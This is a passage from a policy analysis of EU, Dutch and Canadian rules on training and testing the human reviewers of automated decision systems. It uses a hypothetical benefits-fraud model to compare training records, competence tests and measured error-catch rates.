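An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, often by using other software, and may ask a person to approve some of the steps. The amendment mentions agentic AI in a list of technology codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems, but the wording of Articles 14 and 26 is the same for agents as for other systems. Which duties apply depends on how the agent is used. A company whose agent books meeting rooms has only the general duty under Article 4. If the benefits agency let an agent collect a claimant's records, decide that the claim was fraudulent and prepare the suspension for a caseworker to approve with a click, Article 26(2) would most likely cover the caseworker.

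She would also need to know more than a colleague who reviews ordinary flags. The agent might have fetched the wrong person's bank statement three steps earlier, and the final request would still look normal. Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to match the system's level of autonomy as well as its risks and context. At least on that wording, a deployer needs better evidence of competence from people who approve an agent's actions than from people who read a recommendation before acting themselves. She also has more need to know how to stop the agent, since it can do further harm while she is still working out what went wrong.

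### The GDPR and meaningful human involvement

The benefits agency has reason to consider its caseworkers' competence before 2030, because data protection law already applies. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on people. The restriction does not apply if a person plays a real part in the decision. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), cites European guidelines that require oversight to be meaningful "rather than just a token gesture" and the reviewer to be competent.

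Unlike the AI Act, the GDPR does not require the agency to train anyone in particular. But if the caseworkers cannot judge the flags, their approval may not count as human involvement, and the payment suspensions are then legally fully automated decisions. Those are allowed only under an exception, for instance where a law authorises them with suitable safeguards. A deployer that saves money on its reviewers' competence could therefore lose the legal basis for its decisions, which is arguably a stronger incentive than a training duty.

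The draft covers competence and training in separate chapters. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens divides competence into the knowledge and skills to make the decision and an understanding of the algorithm. It suggests asking whether reviewers could make the decision without the algorithm and whether they know basic statistics. People can easily have one kind of competence without the other. The EDPS describes a tool that courts in the Basque Country use to estimate the risk of severe violence by an intimate partner. The judges presumably knew the law well, but they and police officers reportedly often lacked the training to interpret the tool's output, and in some instances followed it uncritically.

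Where nobody knows both the subject and the algorithm, the Dutch authority suggests a team of people who know one or the other. This would probably be compatible with Article 26(2), which refers to "natural persons" in the plural, provided that the team members work together. Caseworkers would not become competent through a statistician they never consult.

For training, the draft offers sample questions to test what reviewers understand, partly drawn from British draft guidance of 2020. They cover how the output changes if certain variables change, which groups the algorithm may flag more often, how often it is wrong, and whether the reviewer can recognise when it probably is. The authority also cites a ruling by an Austrian administrative court that an organisation must train and instruct its reviewers so that they do not adopt an algorithm's results uncritically. The court thus tied training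 to a purpose, which goes further than Article 4 but falls short of a duty to test whether reviewers learned anything.

In the draft, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also suggests that, after training, organisations track how often reviewers reject the algorithm's output, give them feedback on their accuracy, and insert misleading data or outputs to check that they notice. It warns that monitoring can make people less willing to question the algorithm openly. At the benefits agency, a caseworker who knows her manager counts her overrides might overturn fewer flags, or overturn a few at random to look alert.

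Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025) reports that some consultation respondents suggested extra questions for organisations to address when they set up human intervention. The final version of the document came out in July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* summarises it as a set of obligations, saying that reviewers must have adequate AI literacy and that organisations must provide comprehensive training and monitor measures such as override rates. The authority's own announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), presents it more modestly, as practical help. The binding rule is still Article 22, which an organisation could presumably satisfy in some other way.

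The authority has nevertheless pressed the Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax administration, for proof. The Belastingdienst uses automated tools to select people for further checks, and its policy response lists three serious concerns that the authority had raised. One was that human intervention after selection was not always meaningful, or that the tax administration had not yet been able to demonstrate that it was. The second alternative treats missing evidence as a problem in itself. In a letter of 8 August 2025, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) set the condition, among others, that being selected as a risk may significantly affect a person only after meaningful human intervention. A list of completed courses would do little to show that the intervention was meaningful.

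### What the other rules and checklists add

The EU's Platform Work Directive, which covers companies such as ride-hailing and delivery platforms, uses nearly the same wording as Article 26(2). The people who oversee a platform's automated decisions about its workers must have the competence, training and authority that the task requires, including the authority to override. The directive also protects them from dismissal or discipline for doing the job. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Platforms must evaluate at least every two years how automated decisions affect workers, but this evaluation does not cover the overseers' skill.

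The protection from dismissal addresses a real problem. According to the handbook used at the Polish employment offices, the system recorded every change, and Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reports that advisers rarely overrode the algorithm because they feared punishment for mistakes. One adviser from the pilot recalled that the trainer, who had helped to design the tool, warned staff at a training session not to correct the profiles "because the Ministry will check it".

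The most detailed list of possible evidence is the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026 for the EU's own institutions. It lists a documented framework of roles, responsibilities and escalation procedures, and mandatory training on what the system can do and how it may fail, with exercises based on known failures. For critical systems, it adds an up-to-date "competency matrix", a table of the qualities that each role requires. Institutions should also periodically test how reviewers decide without the system's help, which would show whether the benefits agency's caseworkers could still judge a claim if the model went down.

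Much of the rest of the checklist concerns performance. The EDPS suggests setting targets for oversight, such as an error detection rate. It also suggests planting anomalies and recording how accurately and quickly reviewers respond, and auditing a fixed share of decisions, for example 10%. At the benefits agency, a 10% sample would cover 100 flags a week and find about 16 wrongly approved ones, if the auditors could recognise them. The checklist also provides for independent review by more than one person where decisions have serious effects, such as the withdrawal of funds. When the system changes, the institution should reassess its oversight, because earlier training may no longer be valid.

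| | Training | Proof of competence | Checks on reviewers' decisions | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26(2) | Required | Competence required, no method given | Not mentioned | Binding from December 2027 at the earliest |
| Platform Work Directive | Required | Competence required, no method given | Regular evaluation of automated decisions' effects on workers | Binding through national law |
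| GDPR, Article 22, with European guidelines | No separate duty in Article 22 | Reviewer must be competent for the review to count | Oversight must be meaningful, no measure given | Article binding, guidelines interpretive |
| Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, draft of March 2025 | Recommended | Sample questions | Override rates, planted errors, feedback | Guidance |
| EDPS, checklist of May 2026 | Recommended | Competency matrix, tests without the system | Error detection rates, planted errors, sampled decisions | Self-assessment tool |

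The binding rules require reviewers to be competent, but only non-binding documents describe how to prove it. The EDPS says that its checklist is not a formal compliance tool. A deployer that did not test its reviewers with planted errors would not break Article 26(2) for that reason alone. But it would have trouble claiming that nobody knew how to check reviewers, since two public authorities had published methods.

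### The case for requiring proof of competence

A driving school can certify that a learner took 30 lessons, but the learner must still pass a test before driving alone, because other people bear the risk. At the benefits agency, claimants bear the risk. They cannot choose their caseworker, will usually never find out how well that person understood the model, and gain nothing from a course that failed to teach it. Article 26(2) fits this reasoning because it makes competence a condition for being assigned oversight.

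The requirement is also fair to deployers, because they choose their reviewers and can retrain or reassign anyone who fails a test. Testing reviewers on old claims avoids some of the difficulty of judging live decisions, because the agency can choose cases where an investigation has already established the truth.

Competence tests can also benefit reviewers. The Dutch draft cites researchers who warn that organisations may blame reviewers for harm caused by a badly designed algorithm or by the choice to use it. A caseworker whose agency never tested her is in a weak position when a newspaper asks why she stopped an honest family's benefits. A documented test at least shows whether the agency gave the role to someone who could not do it.

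The Polish training session is perhaps the best argument for this view. A completion record would have been accurate, and an inspector who checked only attendance would have found nothing wrong. By asking a few advisers when they would change a profile, the inspector might have discovered the problem within minutes.

### How competent is competent enough?

"Necessary competence" has no threshold. Article 14(4) lists the subjects a reviewer should know about but sets no pass mark, and the words "as appropriate and proportionate" make even the subjects negotiable. If a caseworker recognises six of the ten wrong flags in a test, one inspector might call her competent and another might not. Businesses complained about this kind of uncertainty in the old Article 4, and lawmakers responded by removing the required level. A deployer could reasonably ask why the same vagueness is acceptable in a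 rule with more serious consequences.

The law often works with standards of this sort, which is part of the answer. Physicians must be technically competent, though no statute defines competence as a percentage, and courts work out over time what it means. The word "necessary" also gives some guidance, because what is necessary depends on the task. Someone who decides whether a family keeps its income needs to be better at spotting errors than someone who checks the tags on stock photographs.

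Still, the task does not by itself determine how well a reviewer must perform. If the minimum were doing better than chance, reviewers could pass while missing most of the wrong flags. Suppose the benefits agency overturned 50 of its 1,000 weekly flags by drawing lots. On average, it would clear 10 honest claimants and 40 who were correctly flagged. The caseworkers also overturn 50, but they clear 40 honest claimants and 10 who were correctly flagged. They would pass comfortably, yet 160 honest people still lose their payments every week. A threshold of nine in ten would exclude nearly all of these caseworkers, and perhaps anyone the agency could afford to hire.

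If no realistic level of competence would make the review safe, the problem may be the model. The EDPS argues that a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harmful outcomes should not go into use until its deployer has dealt with the risks. The fraud model, with one flag in five wrong, might well be such a system. A rule about reviewers' competence could then do harm if the agency used reviewers' good test scores to defend a system that it ought to repair or switch off.

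Until the Commission or a court provides a threshold, deployers will have to set their own and be ready to defend it. The benefits agency would have to write down which errors matter most, what share of them a caseworker must recognise in the test, and what happens to people who fall short. It could set the mark low enough for everyone to pass, as it could with the goals of its Article 4 course. But it would then have to explain to an inspector why a caseworker who misses half the wrong flags in a test without distractions has the necessary competence to stop someone's benefits, which would be harder than explaining a missing certificate.

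## The view that the deployer must show the oversight works

On the most demanding view, training is the wrong thing for a deployer to prove, and even proof that staff are competent is not enough. A caseworker who has passed a difficult test can still approve an incorrect flag from the system because she has no time to open the file.

The argument is older than the AI Act. Green (2021) objected in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that governments were relying on human reviewers without checking whether people can do the job.

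### Green's survey of 41 policies

Green collected 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. Of these, 23 were laws or bills and eight were official guidance. The other ten concerned American risk assessments, which predict such things as whether a defendant will be arrested again or whether a child is at risk of neglect. He found the documents by searching for recent legislation and through academic papers, news stories and vendors' manuals, and sorted them by their main principle:

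- Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does.
- Fourteen emphasise discretion, meaning that a person must be free to depart from the algorithm's advice. Canada's directive is one of them.
- Seven require human input to be "meaningful".

The sample is not random, and Green chose the American tools because they were controversial, so the counts are weak evidence of how common each approach is. More importantly, he found that none of the policies required an agency to test how well people work with an algorithm before adopting it.

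He argues that all three approaches fail. An agency can escape a ban on "solely" automated decisions by adding someone who approves everything. Discretion helps only if people override the right outputs, and they often override the wrong ones. Policies that require "meaningful" oversight also require reviewers to understand the algorithm and think independently of it. But explanations can increase misplaced trust, and automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check.

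Green also thinks these policies do harm, because they make bad algorithms look safe and shift the blame to junior staff. For example, police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Better training might have prevented this arrest, but the investigators had not chosen the system.

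### The argument in four premises

The case against relying on proof of training goes roughly like this:

1. The law requires people to review an AI system's output so that its errors do less harm.
2. Trained reviewers often fail to catch those errors.
3. They often fail for reasons that training cannot remove, such as too little time, missing information, no real authority to disagree, or a task that people do badly.
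4. A deployer that relies on reviewers to make a risky system acceptable should have to show that they do.
5. Therefore, proof of training is not enough, and the deployer must show that the oversight works.

Reducing harm is one purpose of oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework by researchers from computer science, psychology, law and other fields, judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. But policymakers also appeal to human dignity and to the idea that officials should respond to individual circumstances. A claimant may value being able to explain her situation to a person, even if that person rarely changes the outcome, and a catch rate would not measure this. The first premise is therefore too narrow to cover everything oversight is for. Still, a caseworker who approves a flag without reading the file does nothing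 for the claimant's dignity either.

Green sometimes overstates the evidence. His abstract describes people as "unable" to perform the oversight that policies expect, while elsewhere he writes that they cannot do it reliably. He cites an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. He also considers it an open question how far better design could help, for instance by having reviewers make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. The argument depends only on the weaker claim that trained reviewers often fail. Mixed evidence is still a reason to test, because if some reviewers succeed and others don't, a deployer cannot know which kind it has without testing them.

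Gaube and colleagues say that a reviewer must have the relevant information available, notice it and interpret it correctly. She must also have the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and an intervention must be feasible. Training can help her notice and interpret information, but it cannot supply a missing bank statement or an extra hour. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites a similar list of four requirements: causal power, epistemic access (roughly, access to the relevant knowledge), self-control and fitting intentions. Robodebt's employees did not fully meet the last requirement.

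Some tasks are also hard for people. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* imagines an AI system that diagnoses 90% of cases correctly, while doctors get 80% right. Suppose the doctors review 100 of the system's diagnoses and catch all ten mistakes, but also overrule one in eight of the 90 correct diagnoses. They introduce about 11 new mistakes, so patients would be slightly better off without the review. Doctors can still help if they make different mistakes from the system, perhaps because they can examine the patient, but a course about AI will not make them better at diagnosis.

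A measurement of how well oversight works reflects all the conditions that affect it at once, including those nobody thought to list. One alternative is to require a longer file that also records how much time reviewers have and who may overturn a decision, and Article 26(2) already mentions authority and support. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, see two problems with checklists of this kind. The list of possible items is endless, and without concrete standards, an organisation can defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible one.

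Green wants regulators to assume that human oversight is ineffective until the agency proves otherwise. This seems fair where the agency chose the algorithm and cites its human reviewers as the reason the public should accept it. One objection is that agencies rarely have to prove that their ordinary decisions are any good. Caseworkers without a model also make mistakes, possibly more of them, and a strict rule for AI alone could keep a worse process in place. Green's proposal partly meets this objection, because the agency must show that the algorithm improves human decisions, which requires finding out how good those decisions were. But the old process continues untested until somebody pays for the study.

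### Whether the AI Act already requires effective oversight

Laux and Ruschemeier reach a similar position by interpreting the Act. As they read it, a provider cannot meet its duty to enable awareness of automation bias just by telling reviewers that the bias exists. They extend the duty to deployers, who control many of the bias's causes.

They also criticise the Act for focusing on awareness. A lighter workload can reduce automation bias without making reviewers more aware of it, and a reviewer who is fully aware of the bias may still be too busy to resist it. This is perhaps their best argument against treating a course as a substitute for effective oversight, because a course on automation bias mainly raises awareness, while the person affected by a decision needs the reviewer to catch the error.

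Deployers can reasonably reply, however, that they must provide suitable people and conditions but need not achieve a particular catch rate. Article 14 requires providers to build systems that people *can* oversee effectively. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal model of penalties and human oversight, reads this as requiring that a person be able to override the system. Under Article 14, oversight also "shall aim to prevent or minimise" risks, and a duty to aim at something sounds more like an obligation of means than one of result. This reply is weak for a deployer that gives reviewers no time to read.

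A court might never see a catch rate, even on Laux and Ruschemeier's reading. They think re-enacting an oversight process after something has gone wrong would usually cost too much, and they expect courts to rely on expert testimony for now. A psychologist could examine what the deployer told its reviewers and check the time stamps on their decisions for signs of inattention. Logs showing that the benefits agency's caseworkers approved most flags within 20 seconds would be damaging evidence, although a court couldn't tell from them how many of those approvals were wrong.

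Data protection law may be stricter. In its SCHUFA judgment, which concerned credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether the final decision rested decisively on an earlier automated one, even where a person had the power to decide differently. Laux and Ruschemeier infer that a deployer can satisfy Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. The benefits agency could have 40 trained caseworkers with full authority and still be subject to the GDPR's rules on automated decisions if, in practice, the flag determines who loses a payment.

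According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, until the first high-risk duties apply in late 2027, only contracts can settle whether human review is real. This seems to overlook the GDPR. But contracts could help in the meantime, for instance if the agency refused to buy a model without results from a trial with caseworkers.

### What the deployer would have to put on paper

Green proposes a two-stage procedure. An agency first writes a report that justifies using an algorithm for a decision at all and provides evidence for any human oversight it plans. It then publishes the report, and the public or a democratically accountable body must approve it before the agency can use the algorithm. One of his models is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

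The evidence would come mainly from experiments before deployment. Developers would start with laypeople, who are cheap to recruit and can reveal basic problems. Developers and the agency would then test practitioners, and the agency would keep monitoring them once the system was in use. The agency would therefore be largely responsible for the evidence about itself, and a city council may not recognise a badly designed experiment. The EDPS recommends regular external audits that cover the people as well as the system. Having somebody outside the agency choose the test cases would also help.

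Similar proposals appeared while the AI Act was being drafted. In *Human Oversight Done Right*, Walter (2023) wanted tests of whether human oversight is suitable for every high-risk application, and feedback for reviewers on their past decisions. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* suggests that, to pass, people should use good advice from an algorithm and ignore or correct poor advice. More recently, Baldini's doctoral project, *Human oversight in Automated Decision-Making*, suggested trying out oversight in regulatory sandboxes, where authorities supervise time-limited tests of new technology.

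A lighter version would let deployers state an assumption where they have no measurement. *READY or Not* (2026), which concerns AI agents in companies, treats the success rate of human review as something to measure or else assume explicitly, and reports reliability together with the cost and the burden on reviewers. A stated assumption would not prove that the oversight works, but if the benefits agency had to write down that it expected caseworkers to catch 70% of wrong flags, a sceptical inspector would know to ask about that figure.

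The proposals are less clear about what the results should be compared with. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three standards for effective oversight, each more demanding than the last. The first is that a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. The second is that reviewers detect the system's errors and decide whether to override it. The third is that people and the system together do better than either would alone. An arrangement could meet one of these standards and fail another.

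It is also unresolved when a deployer should repeat its tests. Langer and colleagues ask whether it should do so after every software update or change of staff, but they do not settle on an interval.

### A trial at the benefits agency

The benefits agency already uses its fraud model, so it is too late for a trial before deployment, but it could hold one before the next major update. It would give caseworkers old, fully investigated claims under the usual weekly target and signature rule, and then try some changes. Suppose the results, scaled to 1,000 flags of which 200 are wrong, look like this:

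| Arrangement | Honest claimants suspended | Correct flags overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Model without any review | 200 | 0 |
| Present review | 160 | 10 |
| Present review after a second course | 150 | 10 |
| Twice the time per file and no signature | 80 | 30 |

The present review is probably better than no review, so the agency would pass if the law required only that. If the law required reviewers to catch four in five wrong flags, which would mean that at most 40 honest people could lose their payments, every arrangement in the table would fail. A rule that requires "effective" oversight without specifying a standard would let the agency choose the easier one.

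The trial also shows that the agency should spend money on extra time and removing the signature rule rather than on a second course. Those two changes spare 80 more people, compared with ten for the course, but only the course would improve the agency's training file.

If the oversight fails, Green would not let the agency continue as before. It could pay for the extra time and test again, or improve the model. It could also keep paying claimants until an investigator has finished, and use the flags only to decide whom to investigate. This last option might prevent more harm than any improvement in the reviewers, because a wrong flag would no longer stop anyone's income. Green would probably go further, since he recommends leaving decisions entirely to people where they require a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, which may well describe the fraud model.

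Even a good catch rate would leave some concerns unresolved. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that the Act's focus on automation bias may encourage providers to design systems that push reviewers to overrule them too often. Green's deeper worry is that effective review can make an unjust system harder to oppose, so his procedure starts with the decision whether to use the algorithm at all.

### Cost, full automation and the continuing need for training

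The most practical objection is the cost. Langer and colleagues point out that testing oversight requires expertise in psychology or human-computer interaction, that one study is often not enough, and that results from one workplace may not apply to another. The benefits agency seems able to bear the cost. If each of its 40 caseworkers reviewed 20 old files, the trial would take 800 reviews, or four-fifths of a normal week's work, plus the researchers' fees. A lender with three loan officers would pay nearly as much for the study's design and learn much less, because three people are too few for a reliable result.

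Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for example by starting with a checklist and testing only where its results are unclear. Providers could also run one trial for many customers. But a provider's trial under comfortable conditions would be weak evidence that oversight works in an office with a weekly target and a signature rule.

A trial will never quite match live work, because caseworkers who know that researchers are watching will probably read more carefully than usual. A pass is therefore weaker evidence than a fail, since reviewers who miss most errors while being watched are unlikely to do better afterwards. This is a good reason to keep measuring after deployment, as Green proposes, but less of a reason to skip the trial.

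More worryingly, a deployer that fails the test might remove the reviewers and keep the system. According to In-Mind, human involvement tends to reduce accuracy where AI exceeds human expertise, so some tests would favour automation. Green accepts this in part, as he thinks governments should rely mainly or entirely on an algorithm when it is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion.

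The benefits agency is not in that position, because its reviewers still prevent some wrong suspensions. But a finance director might decide that 40 caseworkers who each prevent one wrong suspension a week are not worth their cost, and the GDPR would not always rule out cutting their posts. A rule requiring proof of effective oversight would therefore have to state what happens after a failure. The safer default is that the deployer stops using the system for that decision.

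Deployers have to train people even if they can prove that their oversight works. Gaube and colleagues warn that using AI can erode the expertise needed to oversee it, because people get less practice. The agency's best reviewers may be investigators who learned to recognise fraud before the agency bought the model. They could achieve an excellent catch rate this year but retire in five years, leaving colleagues who have only ever reviewed the model's flags. Supporters of the demanding view can accept the need for training, since they object only to treating it as proof that oversight works.

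## What Canada and the United States require of their own agencies

Canada grades its government's AI systems by the harm they could do and sets a training requirement for each grade, so its rules are a good test of whether the law requires stronger proof as the stakes rise. In the 2023 edition, the training requirement rose with the grade, but even for systems whose decisions could do permanent harm, a department only needed a way to check that its staff had completed their courses. A 2024 proposal would have extended training to every grade and removed that check. The United States has a single category of "high-impact" AI. Agencies must both train and assess the people who operate these systems, but they can choose the method.

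### The systems Canada's directive covers

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is an order from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees how the federal government runs itself, rather than a law passed by Parliament. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it applies to about 97 federal institutions. The Canada Revenue Agency is not among them, because its founding law excludes it. The directive covers systems that a department developed or bought after 1 April 2020 and older systems it has changed significantly since, for instance by using them on a new group of people.

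Within those institutions, the directive covers any system that makes a decision affecting someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, or that helps an officer make one. Even hand-written rules can count if they replace or assist a person's judgement. The guide's examples include estimating the probability that a transaction is fraudulent and recommending whether to approve a benefit, so the fraud model from the earlier example would qualify if the benefits agency were a Canadian department. The directive would apply even if caseworkers had to approve every flag, which closes a gap that Green found in policies that restrict only "solely" automated decisions.

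A department that cannot meet a requirement must ask for an exception. It has to name the requirement and explain the difficulty, get approval from its chief information officer and the senior official in charge of the project, and then apply to a central review board. The directive does not cover national security systems, though the Secretariat wants departments to follow as much of it as they safely can.

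### How a system gets its impact level

Before a system goes live, the department completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, in its May 2026 version, has 65 questions about risk, which carry up to 169 points:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
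| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |

The total, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the level. Systems that score up to 25% are at level I, those with 26 to 50% at level II, those with 51 to 75% at level III, and those above 75% at level IV. Another 41 questions cover how the department manages the risks. If it earns at least 80% of the 77 points available for these, it may deduct 15% from its risk score.

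The deduction can lower a system's level. Suppose the fraud model scores 90 points, which is 53% of the maximum and puts it at level III. If the benefits agency also earns at least 62 points for managing the risks, the score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and the model drops to level II. The agency can earn those points for consultations, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. The tool has no separate area for staff training, and a good privacy assessment does not make a caseworker better at spotting a wrong flag. But at level II, the 2023 rules would not require the agency to have a person make the final decision or to put its caseworkers through a course.

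The level is also an imperfect measure of how much harm an error could do. The questions about impact carry fewer points than those about data. A system with the maximum score for impact and zero on everything else would reach 31%, which is only level II. No real system would score that way, but two systems that can hurt people equally badly may still get different levels because one uses more sensitive data.

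The Secretariat tells departments that do not know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, since the department gets no credit for a measure it cannot confirm. For questions about risk, it can make a system look less risky than it is. A department that does not know how long the effects of a wrong decision last would score lower than one that knows they last for years. Departments must complete the questionnaire again before the system goes live, which should fill some of these gaps, and review it on a schedule after that.

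### The training row of the 2023 directive

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat set out what each level requires in Appendix C of the directive. The 2023 edition combined training with several other safeguards:

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical effects of a decision | Reversible and brief | Likely reversible and short-term | Hard to reverse and ongoing | Irreversible and perpetual |
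| Training | None | Documentation on the system's design and functionality | Documentation and completed courses | Documentation, recurring courses and "a means to verify that training has been completed" |
| Human role | Optional | Optional | A person makes the final decision | A person makes the final decision |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert, or a peer-reviewed article | At least one expert, or a peer-reviewed article | At least two experts, or a peer-reviewed article |
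| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

The training row covered only the two weaker of the four kinds of proof. At level II, a department could comply by handing out a manual. At level III, staff had to complete courses, but the department did not need a way to check that they had. It would probably keep a list anyway, because it could hardly answer an auditor without one. Level IV required recurring courses and a way to check that staff had completed them. No level required departments to test what staff had learned or to measure how many errors they caught.

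Section 6.3.7 of the same directive required "adequate" training in the system's design, function and implementation, so that employees could review, explain and oversee how it operates. The section ends with "as prescribed in Appendix C", and the appendix describes training by its format: a document, a course or a repeated course. Without that reference, the section would look much like the competence requirement in Article 26 of the EU AI Act, since a course that left caseworkers unable to oversee the fraud model would hardly be adequate.

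It is unclear whether section 6.3.7 or the appendix should prevail. A claimant's lawyer could argue that the appendix sets a minimum and that the department must do more if the minimum leaves staff unable to do the job. The department could answer that the appendix defines what is adequate at each level. The department probably has the better argument, because the appendix's entry for level I is "None". That entry would make no sense if section 6.3.7 applied independently, since giving staff no training cannot equip them to oversee a system. The lawyer's reading would still be the better policy at levels III and IV, where a person has to make the final decision.

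A reasonable explanation for the light training requirements at levels I and II is that departments could let these systems decide without direct human involvement, which reduced the need to train reviewers. Courses became compulsory at level III, where the directive also began to require a human decision-maker. But departments often use reviewers at level II even though they don't have to, and this explanation doesn't account for them. If the benefits agency got its fraud model down to level II and kept its 40 caseworkers, it would have to give them a manual but not a course.

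It also does not explain why the required proof went no further than completion of training. Between levels III and IV, the required number of experts doubled, and the decision to let the system operate moved from the head of the department to the Treasury Board. For people making irreversible decisions with the system's help, the row on training added only repeat courses and a check that they had completed them. The experts reviewed the system before it went live, when nobody could yet see how staff would behave under normal working conditions. The 2023 edition still did not require a test of people working with the algorithm, which Green had found missing from every policy he surveyed.

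### The changes proposed in the fourth review

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has to review the directive every two years. In November 2024, during the fourth review, it opened a consultation on a new draft. Its *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) shows the draft beside the old text. The draft called for more training but less proof of it.

Under the draft, more people would have received training at every level, because it covered each employee who "develops, uses, manages or makes decisions relating to" automated decision systems. At levels I and II, they would learn to use the system appropriately and explain its functions in general terms, in a way that suited their role. At levels III and IV, the training would also cover technical subjects such as machine learning or AI governance, and it would have to be repeated. If the benefits agency's model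 were at level II, this would be a clear improvement for its caseworkers, because they would get a course about their own work instead of a manual about the software.

But the draft no longer contained the word "adequate", the phrase about being "able to" review and oversee the system, or the means to verify completion. It also gave levels III and IV the same training, so a department whose decisions could do permanent harm would have to give its staff no more training than one whose decisions were hard to reverse. On this row, the proof required would no longer rise with the stakes. The content and frequency of the training still would, but only once, between levels II and III.

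The consultation slides, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), explain the rewritten duty as a way to "add precision as to the type of training required across all impact levels", but give no reason for dropping the completion check. Perhaps officials thought it unnecessary, since departments usually record who takes mandatory courses. The check was also weak proof, but it was the only thing in the training row that an auditor could ask to see, and the draft did not replace it.

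Deleting "adequate" probably matters less than it seems. The word had little effect as long as the appendix defined it, and under the draft the training still had to teach people how to use, oversee, explain or maintain the system, so a course that left out oversight would not have complied. Two years later, the EU's lawmakers removed "sufficient" from Article 4 of the AI Act. Both rules therefore lost, or were due to lose, the term an inspector could have used to object to the quality of what staff had learned. However, the Canadian draft widened the duty at the same time, whereas the EU softened it.

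### Overrides, human review and a signed summary

Outside the training row, the draft came closer to requiring departments to check how well oversight works. A new section 6.3.3 would have required them to document complaints, unexpected impacts and human overrides of the system, and to use the findings to identify and correct problems. In the slides, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat lists this among the protections for people with disabilities and describes it as a duty to document "system failures". The Secretariat therefore treated overrides as evidence about the system, though the same records would also contain some evidence about the reviewers.

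How much evidence an agency has about its oversight depends on complaints. At the benefits agency, the log would show the 50 flags that caseworkers overturn each week, but not the 160 wrong flags they approve, unless the claimants complained. By investigating every complaint, the agency could find errors its oversight had missed, which it could not do by only counting overrides. However, claimants who do not know that a model flagged them may never complain.

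The draft also defined the reviewer's task more clearly at levels III and IV. The 2023 edition required "specific human intervention points" and a human final decision, which a caseworker could satisfy with one click. Under the draft, people would have to review the system's decisions or recommendations "for accuracy and appropriateness" and be able to override them. It seems odd to define the reviewer's job more strictly while removing the only check on whether the reviewer had attended the training for it. A department could test its staff on the new task, but the draft did not require this.

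Finally, the assistant deputy minister in charge of a programme, a senior civil servant, would have to approve a summary of how the system's use is fair, effective, transparent and compliant. The department would send the summary to the Secretariat before the system went live, and the Secretariat would publish an overview every year. Unlike anything in a training file, this proof is a named person's word. It could be valuable if the official asked for good evidence before signing. But the official also runs the programme and presumably wants the system to start on time, and before launch there are no live decisions from which to judge the reviewers.

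### What became of the proposal

The consultation closed on 8 January 2025. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* page gave late spring as the planned publication date. Slides on the website of NAPPO, a North American plant protection organisation, describe the review as complete and the updates as published in June 2025.

Some of the proposals clearly became binding in some form. The guidance for the assessment tool refers to a duty to approve the assessment as well as review it. It also refers to a second reporting duty under section 6.5.2, the number the draft had used for the signed summary. The questionnaire has grown from 85 questions at the time of the consultation to 106.

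The section numbers show, however, that the final text differs from the draft. The section on peer review was 6.3.5 in the 2023 edition and would have become 6.3.6 under the draft. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* numbers it 6.3.7. The duty to consult lawyers was 6.3.10 in both earlier texts and is now 6.3.12. The Secretariat must therefore have added, split or kept sections that the draft did not provide for. The final directive may include the duty to document overrides, which was due to come before peer review and would raise the number of that section, but other changes could also explain the new numbers.

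This guidance does not reproduce the training requirements, so it does not show whether the completion check was dropped, whether the word "adequate" remains, or whether levels III and IV still share one rule. A department that has to train its staff today should follow the June 2025 text, not the 2023 row or the 2024 draft. Those two earlier versions show what the Secretariat was considering, and neither included a competence assessment.

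### What departments publish

Canada is unusually open about its automated systems because departments must publish their impact assessments. In November 2025, for example, the immigration department released one for a model that helps officers decide whether applicants are eligible to extend a study permit. Anyone can download the department's answers from the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal*.

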